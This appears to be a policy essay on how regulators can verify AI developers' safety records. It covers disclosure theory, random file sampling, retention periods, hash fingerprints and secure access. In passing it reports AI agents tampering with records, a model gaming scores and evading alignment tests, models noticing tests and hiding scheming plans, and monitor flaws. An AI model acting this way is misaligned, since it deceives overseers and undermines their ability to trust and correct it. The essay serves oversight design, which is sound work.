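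A regulator that receives a test report knows the report exists, but one that receives nothing cannot conclude that there is no report. The developer may have lost it, may be hiding it, or may never have run the test, and the regulator cannot tell which from the absence alone.

A regulator can prove that a file is incomplete by finding a reference to a missing annex, a gap in a numbered series or an email about a test that has no report. Finding no such traces is only weak evidence that the file is complete, because a careful company could have removed them.

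Documents are most useful for showing whether a text has changed, provided the regulator received something at the time. An agency with its own dated copy can compare the two versions word by word. A developer unwilling to share the text can file a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters even a comma. When the developer later produces the document, the regulator recalculates the code. A match shows that this text existed by the filing date, but not that it was the only version, since the developer could have written two reports and filed the code for the more flattering one.

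The hardest thing to establish from documents is whether they are true. A regulator can recalculate a percentage from raw results or compare a summary with the transcripts, which will catch careless mistakes and clumsy lies. But these checks cannot show that the raw results record what happened. The AI, rather than the company, may have falsified them. METR found that agents at OpenAI had tampered with parts of the record.

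### Reading silence as bad news

Economic theory offers some hope on existence and completeness, because a firm's silence can be informative. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling boxes that hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller may not lie about the number but can reveal as little as he likes. If he says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". If he says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six. Buyers assume the lowest number that fits the statement, so the seller might as well give the true one.

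Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion with a "persuasion game", in which a salesman chooses what to show a customer, or a regulated firm chooses what to show a regulator. Suppose a safety test result can be any number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with every value equally likely. If the regulator at first assumes that a silent firm has the average result, 0.5, every firm with a better result reveals it, and the firms that remain silent average 0.25. Firms between 0.25 and 0.5 now look better if they reveal their results too, which lowers the average of those still silent to 0.125. This continues until no firm gains by staying silent.

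Readers who applied Grossman's rule to Anthropic's August risk report would have assumed the worst consistent with its statement that research was not yet twice as fast. They would have guessed a speedup just below twofold, which matches the internal estimate.

The argument requires that firms cannot lie, that outsiders can check statements at negligible cost, and that outsiders know the firm has the information. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which fails the second condition because nobody can say exactly what "best" means. A developer that calls its safeguards "robust" makes the same kind of claim. Milgrom acknowledges that his model takes verification to an extreme, since the buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests a way to relax this assumption but does not pursue it.

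### When outsiders do not know whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors do not know whether the manager has any information to release, so a firm with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* sets out the mathematics, drawing also on later work by Jung and Kwon.

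The same scale of results shows how much it can hide. Let q be the chance that a safety assessment exists, and let T be the cutoff below which a firm hides its result. Silent firms then come in two groups:

- A share 1 − q of all firms have no assessment, and their models are average, at 0.5.
- A share q × T have an assessment but hide it. Their results lie between 0 and T, so they average T/2.

A regulator who understands this will judge a silent firm by the average of both groups:

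[(1 − q) × 0.5 + qT × T/2] / [(1 − q) + qT]

A firm whose result is exactly T must look equally safe whether it discloses or not. The average above must therefore equal T, which simplifies to:

qT² + 2(1 − q)T − (1 − q) = 0

The positive solution is T = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)). If q is 50%, √0.5 is 0.707, and T = 0.707 / 1.707, or about 0.41.

| Chance that an assessment exists | Results that stay hidden | Share of firms that are silent | Share of silent firms that are hiding something |
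|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Below 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | Below 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | Below 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | Below 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 100% | None | None | – |

If half of firms have an assessment, a firm with the worst possible result can stay silent and be treated as if it had scored 0.41. Even if nine in ten have one, firms withhold about a quarter of the results, and those are the results a regulator most needs. A regulator is therefore much better off being nearly certain that an assessment exists than strongly suspecting it.

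These figures depend on several assumptions:

- Firms can withhold a result but cannot falsify it, and a firm without an assessment cannot prove that it has none.
- Everyone agrees on q and on the spread of results.
- Whether an assessment exists has nothing to do with how dangerous the model is.
- Disclosure costs nothing, and nobody penalises silence.
- Firms care only about how safe they look now, and regulators judge silent firms by their average.

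The third assumption is probably the least realistic for AI. A developer that expects a bad result can skip the test, so models without an assessment may be more dangerous than average. A regulator should therefore be more suspicious of a developer that provides no assessment than the table suggests.

Disclosure can also be expensive, for example if it reveals a trade secret. In another model Smith presents, outsiders know that the result exists, but the firm pays a cost c to disclose it. The cutoff satisfies T − c = T/2, so T = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, results below 0.2 stay hidden even though nobody doubts that they exist. This model suits marked redactions better than Dye's does, because the regulator can see that something is missing. Smith applies it to the passages that American companies cut from contracts in their securities filings. The model also suggests that firms should disclose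 more under confidential access than under a duty to publish, since showing a secret to one official usually costs less than showing it to every competitor.

However, Smith cites research finding that managers disclose bad news more often than these models predict, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits. Anthropic may have published its own lapses for similar reasons.

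### Drawing files from a list

Regulators rarely have time to read everything, so it matters who chooses what they read. Milgrom shows that when a buyer can take in only some of a seller's information, the seller will present the most favourable pieces. A regulator that asks a developer for ten of its 40 assessments should expect the ten best. It can allow for this by assuming that the other 30 are no better than the worst of the ten, but only if it knows that the other 30 exist.

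A random draw takes the choice away from the developer. Suppose a developer has carried out 40 assessments and has withheld or falsified four of them. An inspector with a complete list draws ten at random and asks to see them. The chance that the first problem file is among the 30 not drawn is 30/40. If it is, the chance that the second also escapes is 29/39, and so on:

(30/40) × (29/39) × (28/38) × (27/37) = 0.30

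The inspector therefore has about a 70% chance of drawing at least one of the four. Drawing 20 files would raise this to about 95%.

An inspector may draw a problem file without recognising it. A withheld file is obvious because the developer fails to produce it, but a falsified file may look normal. If all four problem files are falsified and the inspector recognises a falsified file only half the time, the chance of catching at least one in a draw of ten falls to 42%.

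The completeness of the list matters even more. If the developer leaves two of the four files off it, the inspector draws from 38 and has a 46% chance of picking at least one of the other two. If it leaves off all four, the chance is zero however many files the inspector draws. A legal duty to keep a list would help, but somebody would still have to check the list against something the developer did not write for that purpose.

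Computing hardware offers one such check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, recommends that auditors find out how much computing power a company has and how it uses it. The proposal says that gaps in these accounts could mean the company does not fully understand its own activities or is trying to mislead the auditors. If the listed projects account for only 80% of the computing power used, for instance, the auditor can ask about the other 20%. This should work better for finding an undeclared training run than an undeclared test, because many tests use too little computing power to leave a noticeable gap.

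### Models used only inside the company

Outsiders are least likely to know what exists when a developer keeps a model to itself. Regulators normally decide whether an activity falls under their rules, then demand information, assess compliance and enforce the law. Kwon and Casper argue that this sequence fails for internal models. To know whether the rules apply, a regulator needs facts such as how much computing power the developer used in training and what staff do with the model. But it may have no authority to demand those facts until it has shown that the rules apply.

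The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would ban developers from deploying a model if they refused officials' requests for material, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore breach the bill and use a powerful model internally for years without outsiders finding out, unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

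The problem is less severe for the largest developers. Regulators already know that OpenAI and Anthropic exist, and New York will have a register of such companies. But regulators lack a list of each company's internal models and the assessments of them. Until Anthropic mentioned Model 2, an outsider had little reason to think that an assessment of it existed. This is close to the top row of the table, where almost every below-average result stays hidden and an outsider can learn almost nothing from a developer's silence.

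SB 53 and the RAISE Act call for developers to review risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines the word. A developer with no assessment to show can therefore say its use was not yet extensive. Developers can also decide for themselves which changes to a model are large enough to require a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then retrains every day in February. By March it may be a substantially different system, even though no single change was big enough to trigger a disclosure under the company's own criteria.

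Europe has a similar gap. Kwon and Casper find that when a model never reaches the market, regulators mainly receive the company's general safety framework, plus a report if something goes seriously wrong. Regulators may therefore learn of an accident without having seen any of the decisions that led to it.

Charnock and colleagues propose regular reports on internal models, at least every 90 days and sooner after a significant change. They give priority to four questions:

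- Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

A regulator would learn much more from the answers than from a general assurance that risk is low. It could also compare specific claims over time. For example, if a company reports that its internal models are much better at hacking than its public ones, the regulator can ask for the tests behind that claim.

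Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how many internal models are in use at once and how long each has been running, but ranked this below other questions. That ranking is reasonable for judging risk, since one dangerous model matters more than ten harmless ones, but a regulator checking whether a file is complete needs the number of models first. Developers should be able to supply it easily, because Charnock and colleagues expect them to draw up an inventory of their internal models in order to report on them at all.

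### What a complete file leaves open

Even if the file is complete, unaltered and honest, the regulator still has to decide whether the tests were any good. For example, a report might describe 100 attempts to get past a safeguard, all of which failed. If the safeguard lets through 3% of attempts, the chance of seeing no success in 100 independent tries is 0.97^100, or about 5%. The result is therefore just about compatible with a safeguard that would let through 30,000 of a million attempts. If the testers used weak attacks, a skilled attacker could succeed far more often, and running more weak attacks would not reveal this.

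Tests can also miss the problems they are meant to find. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites Hacker-Opus, an Anthropic model that seeks high scores at the expense of the task's purpose. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, although the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face. Even an accurate report of those tests would have given a regulator false reassurance about the model.

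Tests of a finished model may miss a tendency to scheme that increased during training and then became hidden, for instance because the model learned to describe its plans in innocent terms. Models can also recognise that they are being tested. In one training run of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the developer can record its behaviour accurately and still learn little about how it behaves at other times.

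Even a good test of one system may be a poor guide to the company as a whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an abstraction error. An auditor might examine a well-protected public chatbot and miss an internal version with wider permissions. A report might also be out of date, as the FAA's safety analysis of MCAS was. The developer may have connected the model to new tools or loosened a filter since the report was written. Parts that are safe on their own can also be dangerous together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help with them when another program splits the work into innocent-looking steps.

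### What testing, interviews and insiders add

When a file relies on poor tests, the best remedy is to test the system directly. A regulator with access to the system can use stronger attacks than the developer did and check whether the safeguards work together, for example whether a monitor notices an agent's harmful action and its alert reaches a person in time to stop it. Charnock and colleagues' work on embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's, explains why documents can miss such failures. METR described one of the flaws it found in Anthropic's monitoring as "highly non-obvious" without knowledge of the company's systems.

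Testers face some of the same obstacles as readers. They can only test models they know about, and the copy a developer prepares for them may differ from the one its staff use. Later tests also cannot show why a company released a model in July or what its managers knew at the time. A regulator needs the records from July to find that out.

Interviews help a regulator judge how far to trust a company's records. The engineers who run a monitoring system know about shortcuts and weak spots that nobody has written down, and their accounts may differ from the official procedure. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends asking how the company produces its documents and what incentives their writers have. For example, a risk assessment deserves less trust if its author's bonus depends on the release date. But employees may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels that evaluators cannot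 see.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that most embedded assessments will need documents, interviews and testing together. Evaluators can use incident logs to decide which safeguards to attack and whom to question, and the answers can lead them to further documents. OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised evaluators the kind of access that Anthropic has begun to give METR, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. Like scientists' data availability statements, such promises are untested until someone tries to use them. The European Commission has a legal power to test models that does not depend on these promises.

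Whistleblowers can reveal that a record or a model exists, which is what the other methods are least able to do. Kwon and Casper think insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations involving internal models. SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, with monthly updates on the investigation. But an employee has to notice the problem, realise that it matters legally and accept a risk to their career, so a regulator cannot treat the absence of complaints as evidence that a file is complete.

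### Liability for false statements

A developer could reply that this undervalues written statements. If a safety claim that a company has published or filed later turns out to be false, regulators will have a written record that the company cannot easily deny, and both California and the EU can fine it for misleading claims. In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would find reports hard to verify, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead.

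Liability is more effective against outright lies than against omissions or vague descriptions. To sustain a false test result, a company may have to keep its logs, emails and employees' accounts consistent for years, and a single former employee could expose it. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that firms weigh the costs and benefits of disclosure even when the law requires it and penalises firms caught withholding information.

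In the earlier example, if an assessment exists half the time, firms hide results below 0.41. An expected penalty of 0.1 for hiding a result, measured on the same scale as the results, lowers that threshold to 0.32. The expected penalty must reach 0.5 to stop firms from hiding results entirely, because if no other firm were hiding anything, a silent firm would look average, and a firm with the worst result would gain 0.5 by staying silent.

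A frontier developer could easily gain more from looking average instead of dangerous than it would lose from California's maximum fine of $1 million, and it might never be caught. Lawsuits and lost customers may add much more to the expected cost of misleading a regulator, especially after an accident. Liability works better for specific claims than for the vague promises common in safety frameworks. If a developer reports that human experts review 90% of changes to its training process, an investigator can later compare that figure with the records.

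## Which retention, filing and access rules the evidence favours

An investigator can check a developer's figures only if the records behind them still exist. SB 53 requires developers to keep redacted passages for five years, but two cases from older industries show that five years can be too short. Boeing tested MCAS in a simulator in 2012, and the first 737 MAX crash was in 2018. Under a five-year rule counted from the test, Boeing could have destroyed the record in 2017. Cochrane's reviewers asked for the data behind the 2003 Tamiflu paper in 2009, a year after a five-year period would have ended.

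Both products were still in use when investigators started asking questions, so a retention period counted from the end of use would have covered both. These cases are not a random sample, because people rarely look for the old test records of a product that works well. But retention rules exist for the products that fail, so the case for counting from the end of use is strong. There is much less evidence on the right number of years. A sensible rule would require developers to keep records for ten years from release, as in the EU's Code, or until five years after the model is withdrawn, as in SB 1047, whichever ends later.

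A model should count as withdrawn only once the company's own staff have also stopped using it. Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 relied partly on experience with Opus 4.5, and a reviewer checking such an argument needs the older model's records. Developers should therefore keep a model's records for as long as they keep the records of any later model whose report relies on them. An overseer's request or a serious incident should also stop the deletion of relevant records. Roche took nearly four years to deliver its full reports, and a developer that stalled for that long could otherwise let the retention period expire.

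### Which records to keep, and who keeps them

Developers should keep enough for an outsider to recalculate every number in a model report: the test questions, full results, scoring code, exact versions of the model and its safeguards, and the document recording the decision to release. The evidence for including code and methods is fairly good, since incomplete descriptions of the analysis were the most common obstacle when Hardwicke and colleagues tried to recalculate reported results.

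Storage costs are a weak objection to retaining transcripts. If the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched average 100 kilobytes each, they take up about 48 terabytes, which would cost about $12,000 a year to store at 2 cents per gigabyte per month. Even if they were a hundred times longer, storage would cost about $1.2 million a year, which a company with revenue above $500 million can afford.

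Privacy is a better objection, since many transcripts record conversations with customers or contractors. Ordinary conversations should therefore be exempt from the long retention period, which legislators can limit to tests, incidents and any conversations that a report relies on.

Each model report should also name a custodian, an office that holds the records and answers requests for them. Many requests to scientists failed because their email addresses no longer worked. A company's addresses are less likely to stop working, so this evidence is only moderately strong for AI, but a custodian costs almost nothing. Once a year, the custodian should open a sample of the files and sign a statement that they are still readable.

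Mergers and closures need explicit rules, although there is no direct evidence on what happens to AI developers' records in either case. A buyer should take over the seller's duties, and a company that closes should first transfer its records to an independent archive and pay for their storage. Most duties under the state laws depend on the previous year's revenue, so a failing company could argue that its duties had lapsed. Legislators should state that a duty to keep an existing record continues even if revenue falls.

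### Full reports, summaries or a list

Journals that required authors to deposit their data at publication got far more of it than researchers who asked for it later. This supports requiring developers to file full frameworks and model reports by the day they release a model. Even an accurate summary, such as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", is a poor substitute for the full documents.

A small office could read every model report that developers file, despite the common worry that it would be overwhelmed, but it could not read the underlying records. If ten developers each filed four 300-page reports a year, an official who reads 20 pages an hour could finish all 12,000 pages in 600 hours, about a third of a working year. Spending one minute on each of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts would take the same official about 4,500 working years, so the underlying records should stay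 with the developer until somebody asks for them. An official must still open every filed report, because otherwise developers could file reports without results, as some European trial sponsors did.

The most useful document to file may be a short list of all the developer's safety assessments. In Dye's model, firms stop hiding bad results when outsiders are certain that the firms have results. A list brings regulators closer to that certainty without giving them anything dangerous to store. The support for this is mostly theoretical, but New York City's experience with hiring audits is consistent with it.

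Each test's entry would need a number in an unbroken series, the start date, the model version, the danger being tested for, the team responsible and the test's status (finished, abandoned or still running). Developers should add the entry when the test starts. If they wait for the result, they can leave out a test with a bad result without creating a gap in the series.

Developers run too many tests to list every run. Anthropic's review of its three break-ins alone covered 141,006 test runs. Developers could instead group runs into assessments and list those that inform a model report or a decision to use or release a model. This gives them some room to leave out an awkward assessment by calling it an informal experiment. Interviews and accounts of computing power can catch some of these omissions, but probably not the small ones.

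Developers could file the list confidentially, since even a title can reveal what a model can do. One list could probably serve several states, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois share their scope, definitions and core obligations (Dunne, 2026). New York may not need a new law, because its AI office can already consider further reporting requirements.

### What a fingerprint proves

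Regulators can check later whether a document has changed, without holding a copy in the meantime, if the developer files its hash on the day staff finish writing. SHA-256, a widely used public formula, turns a file of any length into a hash, a code of 64 letters and digits. When the regulator obtains the report, it can recalculate the hash and compare it with the one filed. To swap reports without changing the hash, a developer would have to prepare two in advance, one frank and one flattering, with the same hash. Finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2^128 (3.4 × 10^38) attempts, or roughly ten billion billion years for a computer that tried a trillion files a second.

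That calculation assumes that nobody finds a shortcut. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency has urged immediate action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. This may not affect fingerprints, but one filed in 2027 may have to last until the late 2030s. Regulators should therefore be able to demand a new fingerprint, made with a newer formula, while the old one is still sound.

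The method also works for huge collections. The developer calculates a code for each transcript, joins the codes in pairs, calculates a new code for each pair, and repeats this until one code remains. Filing that code commits the developer to the whole collection. To show later that a particular transcript was among 481 million, the developer needs to supply only the transcript and 29 of the other codes, because 29 rounds of pairing reduce 481 million codes to one.

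Saving a report in a new format changes its fingerprint, so the custodian must keep the original file. If a document is very short, such as a single test score, an outsider could guess its contents by calculating the fingerprint of every possible score. Adding a long random string to the file before calculating its fingerprint prevents this.

A false report, or one that leaves out half the tests, still has a valid fingerprint. A developer could also submit fingerprints for several versions and later pick one. Regulators can make this harder by requiring every fingerprint to belong to a numbered entry on the list and allowing officials to demand the file behind any of them. Nobody can recover a deleted file from its fingerprint, so regulators would also need a rule requiring developers to keep the files.

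### Keeping a copy outside the company

Research on scientific data shows that an independent archive protects against loss and stalling. But that evidence comes mostly from public archives, and confidential safety documentation is much more tempting to steal. Attackers have already tried to reach METR's internal data, and a single archive holding every developer's unredacted reports would be an even better target.

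Encryption partly addresses this objection. A developer could encrypt the file before depositing it and split the key into three shares, any two of which would unlock the file. The developer, the regulator and a court-appointed trustee would each hold one share. The archive could not read the file, the regulator could not read it alone, and the developer could not block access if the regulator and the trustee agreed.

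If each holder had a 5% chance of losing its share to a thief over ten years, the chance of a thief getting at least two would be:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007, or about 0.7%

The thief would also need the encrypted file. The 5% is an invented figure, and the real risk could be higher because one skilled group might attack all three holders. Given the security objection, the developer should keep detailed biological test results, working attacks on safeguards and model weights itself, and file only a fingerprint. Independent custody makes more sense for model reports and decision papers, which would do less damage if they leaked and are harder to replace if a company loses them.

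### Deadlines and silence

The FDA's warning letters are good evidence for setting a short deadline and naming the missing document. Most recipients filed their overdue trial results within weeks, even though many presumably still had to prepare them. An AI developer with a custodian and a numbered list should be able to produce an existing file in five working days. It could have 30 to answer questions that require new analysis.

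Small daily fines are unlikely to make a frontier developer comply. New York's fine of $1,000 a day for failing to register comes to $365,000 a year, or 0.07% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. Developers are more likely to respond if they lose something they want by not answering, as authors can lose publication and drug companies can lose approval. For AI, officials could block a developer's next release until it answers. This is the best-supported penalty for not answering, but also the hardest to pass, since the state laws give officials no power over releases.

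A regulator without that power could assume that a listed but missing assessment had the worst plausible result until the developer produces it. Grossman's argument about silent sellers supports this rule, but only when the regulator knows that the assessment exists. The developer should also have a chance to show that it lost the file innocently.

### Reading the full text

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best evidence for letting overseers read unredacted documents. The reviews show that redactions can matter, but not how often.

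R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed transparency reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities and impose heavy compliance burdens. That is a good argument against publishing everything, but letting overseers read the documents in a secure room at the developer's offices would address most of it. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed similarly restricted access, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Independent evaluators would read unredacted risk reports and system cards, without copying or keeping confidential material, and publish a review of whether the redactions were appropriate.

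One afternoon in a secure room may not be enough, since METR's investigators needed three visits to OpenAI. Overseers should therefore be able to take notes, bring specialists, question staff and come back. The developer could check the notes for trade secrets, but should not be able to remove criticism. Trade secrecy does justify withholding details that an overseer does not need to judge risk, such as a training method that competitors could copy.

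Staff might also write less candidly if they expect officials to read their work. There is little direct evidence of this, but it is plausible, especially if the documents could be used in a lawsuit. Lawmakers could reassure staff by shielding the documents from public-records requests and exempting rough drafts, private notes and legal advice. The exemption should not cover test results or the final decision paper. That paper should also record serious disagreements, since an overseer may learn more from an engineer's objection than from the text everyone agreed on.

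### Requests without warning

Most of what is known about whether scientists keep their promises to share data comes from people who requested the data and counted what arrived. Overseers could test AI developers the same way, by picking an entry from the list at random and requesting the file without warning. They would record how long the developer took to send it, whether the fingerprint matched and whether the file was complete enough to use.

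A few requests cannot show that a system is reliable. If a developer fails to produce one listed file in ten, the chance that it would pass 12 monthly tests in a row is 0.9^12, or 28%. It would take 29 tests to bring the chance of passing them all below 5%. At one file a month, that would take nearly two and a half years, though an overseer could ask for several files at once.

The evidence strongly supports test requests as a way to measure access, but nobody has tested whether they also improve it. A developer might give obvious tests special treatment, so officials should make them look like ordinary requests. They should also read the documents they receive. The burden is small, and the overseer could publish its success rate without revealing anything about the files.

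### Whether published documents are enough for now

Some analysts would wait before adding any of these rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. On this view, published frameworks and incident reports hold developers to their commitments without requiring methods that will soon be obsolete. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, similarly says that laws like California's new one on independent testing become outdated almost immediately.

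The objection to writing detailed technical requirements into law is sound. A law that named today's safety tests would soon waste time on outdated ones, and a fixed list of dangers could miss new ones. But a duty to keep a file, record its date and produce it on request doesn't depend on which tests are in use. Legislators could put these duties in the law and let an agency update what model reports must contain.

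With published documents, the public also has to rely on the developer to disclose its own problems. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that without strong outside verification, officials may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits. They wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

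In the OpenAI dispute over missing risk tiers, outsiders spotted the possible violation from published documents alone, but they would have needed internal records to settle it. Published documents are a reasonable place to start, but there is enough evidence to add less burdensome rules on retention, lists and access now. The evidence for more burdensome rules, such as independent custody of every file, is weaker.

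### Where current proposals stand

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the closest to existing law. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own safeguards and government bodies checking their claims. It says California still has to decide how much detail to require in frameworks and how to sort incident reports. It also says the state must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A list of assessments and regular test requests would fit this approach well. The contributors know the subject well, but some have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or California's Office of Emergency Services and are no longer outsiders.

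California has also begun to regulate AI auditors. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Under the July version of SB 813, a new commission would write audit standards and could suspend auditors for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or poor documentation. Auditors with more expertise could qualify as independent verification organisations, which assess whether a system goes well beyond the legal minimum.

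Neither scheme, as the committee describes it, requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. Industry groups had complained that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent", so it is sensible to set standards for auditors before requiring audits. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, similarly argues that the third-party audits and comparable reports in a federal blueprint depend on prerequisites that the blueprint does not state. Reliable records are surely one of them, because an auditor cannot check files that the developer has deleted.

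California's official recommendations of 18 November go further. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It would also expand incident reporting and could order an emergency shutdown. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The proposed Assure Act would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (7 December 2026). Covering development would help with internal models, which outsiders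 currently know least about.

The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. In Congress, the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would rely on independent verification organisations, whereas the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the draft Act would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

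Evaluators who work inside a company can find out which models and assessments exist without guessing what to ask for. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes embedded federal examiners modelled on those at large banks and nuclear plants. Evaluators may become too friendly with the people they watch, though rotation would help. They would still need good records of decisions made before they arrived.

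Europe is at an earlier stage. The European AI Office has organised a workshop on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk, which creates no duties. But the office can already demand documents and test models, so it could probably use embedded evaluators sooner than an American agency that needs a new law first.

### One model report, from first test to deletion

The better-supported rules fit together in a fairly simple procedure. Imagine a large developer that plans to release a model on 15 March 2027.

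On 1 February the developer's staff begin testing whether the model can help with cyberattacks. They add the assessment to the list that day, and the regulator receives the entry automatically. By the end of the month the list has 40 entries for this model. Staff abandoned two of the assessments, which stay on the list with the reason they were abandoned.

Suppose a developer finishes its model report on 1 March. It files a fingerprint of the report and another covering all the underlying records, and deposits an encrypted copy of the report with an independent archive. The report names the custodian. By the release date, the regulator has the full text and the public has a version with every cut marked and explained. The developer keeps the details of working cyberattacks and lets officials read them in a secure room on its premises.

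In April two officials visit for three days. They read the restricted passages, draw ten of the 40 assessments at random and question the engineers who ran them. In September the developer loosens one of the model's filters. It files an amended report with a new fingerprint and keeps the old version.

In May 2028, the regulator requests the file for assessment 17 without warning. The custodian sends it in three days, and the fingerprint matches, but the scoring code is missing. The regulator counts the delivery as incomplete and gives the developer five more working days to find the code. If the developer misses that deadline, the regulator treats the assessment as a failed test and, where the law allows, blocks the next release.

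The developer withdraws the model from public use in June 2031, but its staff use it until 31 December 2032. If SB 53's five-year retention period runs from publication, it ends on 15 March 2032, while staff are still using the model. In 2034 a competitor buys the developer. Before the sale closes, the buyer names a new custodian, who opens the files and checks every fingerprint.

The ten-year period from release ends on 15 March 2037 and the five-year period from last use ends on 31 December 2037, so the later date applies. The custodian then checks for open requests, unresolved incidents and newer reports that rely on these records. If there are none, the developer and the archive may delete their copies. The regulator keeps the list and the fingerprints, which take up less space than a photograph.
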